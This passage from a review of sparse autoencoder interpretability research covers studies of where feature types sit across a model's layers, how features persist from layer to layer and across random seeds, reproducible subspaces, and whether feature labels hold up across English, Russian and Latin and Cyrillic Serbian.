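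In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a pattern that looks like the reverse. They trained a single SAE on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, a program chose the layer whose activation vector mattered most to the prediction of the next token, and the SAE trained on that vector. The program estimated each vector's importance by multiplying the vector by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the vector.

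GPT-4o sorted 100 of the resulting features into four types, and Zeng and colleagues recorded which layers each feature's top-activating tokens came from. The last row of the table gives the total layer choices for all tokens, as a baseline.

| Type of feature | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| Concept expressed by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
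| Context or discourse pattern | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Token-level, syntactic or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| All tokens | 36.6% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

Token-level features came mostly from middle and deep layers, while features for concepts and discourse came mostly from shallow ones. For one token-level feature, which responds to titles such as "Mr" and "Dr", all the top tokens came from layer 8. For another, which responds to the day numbers in dates, nearly all came from layer 10. But token-level features were overrepresented in the middle layers and hardly at all in the deep ones (40.1% against a baseline of 37.3%).

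Each row of the table shows how one type of feature is split across depths, not the mix of types at each depth. Combining the rows with the type shares from the sample used to check GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of that mix. If every feature supplied the same number of tokens, token-level features would make up about 10% of the shallow group, 60% of the middle group and 31% of the deep group.

These figures rest on few features. GPT-4o put only 6% of the checked sample in the context type, and 87% of the features in the depth analysis drew their top tokens from a single layer, so one feature can change a whole row of figures. A feature for words such as "but" and "however" drew all 64 of its top tokens from layer 6, which may account for most of the context type's 22.3% share in the middle layers. The human check compared only each type's overall share, not its share in each layer. For example,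 people labeled 19% of features token-level, and GPT-4o labeled 23%. Those overall shares could match even if people and GPT-4o often disagreed about individual features.

Zeng and colleagues don't treat the result as evidence against the common view. Their method picks the layer that matters most for predicting the next token, which may not be the layer where a type of feature is most common. It also leaves out layers 0 to 2, where many of the token detectors should be if the common view is right. The result is better evidence that a feature's type is a poor guide to where it matters for prediction.

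The mix also varies between models and texts. Ma and colleagues found that 30% to 78% of candidate reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, had more than half of their total activation on their own top 30 tokens. The candidates were the features that best separated reasoning from other text, so the range may not apply to features in general.

### Following features from one layer to the next

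Two layers with the same mix of categories may still have different individual features. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, an early attempt to trace features through a model, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer.

Balcells and colleagues compared features in different layers using the correlation between their activations and three measures based on when they fire. Suppose a feature fires on "evidence" 100 times, and a feature in the next layer fires on 40 of those tokens and nowhere else. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later one also fires, here 0.4. Necessity is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier one also fires, here 1. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the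 number on which at least one does, here also 0.4. High necessity with low sufficiency suggests that the later feature is a specialised version of the earlier one. For example, they found a layer 2 feature that fires on "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a layer 4 feature that fires mainly on evidence in court.

A feature counted as passed on if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a feature in the next layer. By this strict standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. The features that disappeared did not seem to be in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They may have split or merged. Some new features behaved like combinations of old ones. For example, a feature for lamb fired almost only when a feature for sheep and a feature for the word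 "Lamb" both fired.

Matching features across layers can also reveal bad labels. One feature stayed almost unchanged through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. GPT-3.5's explanations for it included "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4. The feature fires on nearly the same tokens at both layers, so at least one label is too narrow or too broad. Researchers can run this check on every layer without human labels.

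High correlation doesn't show that the earlier feature causes the later one to fire. When Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier features, the effects were only weakly related to the correlations. Rare features can also correlate by chance if they fire together fewer than ten times.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) compared SAEs from successive training checkpoints of a language model. It found that token-level features often kept firing on the same tokens, while some developed into features for broader concepts.

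### What changes with the random seed

The strictest test of recurrence keeps the model, layer and data the same and changes only the SAE's random starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs this way on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the training data in the same order each time. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could fire on any one token.

Each feature in one SAE was matched to the feature in each of the others with the most similar decoder direction, provided their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03, so a match is very unlikely to be chance, but matched directions can still be about 45 degrees apart. Two features in one SAE can match the same feature in another, but requiring one-to-one matches gave a set of matched features that overlapped 98% with the original set.

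A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match. The average was about 0.75. About half of the features were stable (a rate of at least 0.95), and 8% to 10% were unstable (a rate of 0.05 or below), though the paper's tables differ slightly.

| | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation density | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Typical low-entropy features | Punctuation and formatting | Single words and close synonyms |
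| Typical high-entropy features | Fragments found in many words | Concepts that many words can express |
| Explanations containing "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Explanations containing "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Unstable features also generally had lower token entropy. Stable features got higher detection scores and were 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect one. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because each feature was tested on only 14 snippets and a single wrong answer ruled out a perfect score. But the explanations themselves differed enough that GPT-5, reading only their text, correctly sorted 88 of 100 into stable and unstable.

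Category counts from a single SAE call for the most caution when they involve spelling features. An SAE may contain a feature for words beginning with "Tro" that would rarely appear in SAEs trained with other seeds. The share of spelling features could still be similar across seeds, which is easy to check by running the classifier on several SAEs trained with different seeds.

Unstable features contribute less than stable ones to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind, and removing stable features did far more damage, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for the unstable features' lower density.

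The share of unstable features depends heavily on the model, the layer, and the SAE's size and design. In GPT-2 it fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10, and in Gemma-2-2B from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. The pattern across layers was less regular in Pythia-160M. At layer 7 of that model, the share was 6.2% in an SAE with 16,384 features and 46.8% in one four times as large. A standard ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. Longer training reduced the share only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

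Measuring stability also reveals a problem that explanation scores can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, few features were stable, but many still got high detection scores.

Most researchers can't train 96 SAEs, but a few are enough for a rough check. With three extra seeds, a stable feature has at least an 86% chance of having a match in all three, and an unstable one has at most a 14% chance of having a match in any. Features in between are hard to classify, since one with a reappearance rate of 0.75 still has a 42% chance of having a match in all three.

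### Reproducible subspaces

Two SAEs can cover the same region of activation space with different sets of directions, so a feature that appears in only one of them isn't necessarily noise.

The space that a set of features spans, called a subspace, can be reproducible even when the individual features are not. Suppose one SAE has three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The highest cosine similarity between a feature in the first set and one in the second is 0.67, so none of them match. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so either can describe any vector in it.

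Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of one seed's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other seeds almost as well as for its own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one seed worked about as well on another, so these features seem to occupy a distinctive region.

They also built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every seed, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a crowded subspace is enough to produce unstable features, though the researchers acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may arise in other ways.

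The region shared by GPT-2's unstable features is also large, occupying about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions by the study's measure of effective dimension, compared with about 620 for the stable features. We learn little about what a feature responds to from knowing that it belongs to such a region. It would be safer to label related unstable features as a group than to give each one a precise explanation.

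Another option is to combine SAEs trained with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many SAEs, removed duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and the average interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. It did slightly worse on two other tests, which measure how well changing a few features affects one concept without affecting others.

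### The same sentence in different languages and scripts

A label can also fail on the same feature in the same SAE when the text changes. Scores vary between corpora, but corpora differ in subject as well as wording, so a lower score doesn't show which difference caused it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, held the meaning fixed by using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from one to the other without changing a word.

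The study used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers checked the paraphrases, correcting them where necessary. Karne ran the sentences and paraphrases through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features fired on the last token of each.

The first part used Jaccard similarity to compare the sets of features that fired on two versions of a sentence. The average overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 for paraphrases in English, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore seem to follow meaning across languages.

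The second part tested Neuronpedia's labels at four layers. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described a subject, such as "political leaders". If a label is right, its feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the features failed to fire on those versions.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
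|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed the two Serbian versions 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as the English paraphrase. At layer 16, the ratio was only 1.4. It grew with depth because misses became more common in Serbian and rarer in English.

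The selection process inflates the gap between languages. Every feature had already fired on the English original, which gives the English paraphrase an advantage over Serbian. Karne therefore treats the measured gap as an upper limit. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither form of Serbian was used in the selection. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, even though the sentences were identical apart from the alphabet. Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of the four forms in the model's training data, which could explain the difference, but Karne had no direct way to test this.

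Some of the misses reflect inaccurate labels more than a problem with Serbian. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that the label at least partly described the feature's top examples in 92% of them, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the rest, the feature had fired on English and Russian sentences that its label didn't describe. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on an English sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, which the label doesn't fit, and missed the Cyrillic version.

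Recording only the last token may also have added misses. A feature that fires on "skier" early in a sentence could fire correctly on the Serbian word and still not fire on the last token. A stricter test of the labels would count firings anywhere in the sentence.

Karne repeated the first part, on overlap between sets of features, with Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern was the same, though the overlaps were lower in Llama. Karne repeated the second part, on labels, with only the two Gemma models. At the deepest layer tested, the miss rate was 10.0% for English and 32.6% for Serbian in the 12B model, and 5.9% for English and 53.8% for Serbian in the 1B model. The gap between scripts also grew with depth in both models. No one has yet repeated the label test outside the Gemma family or with labels from a source other than Neuronpedia.
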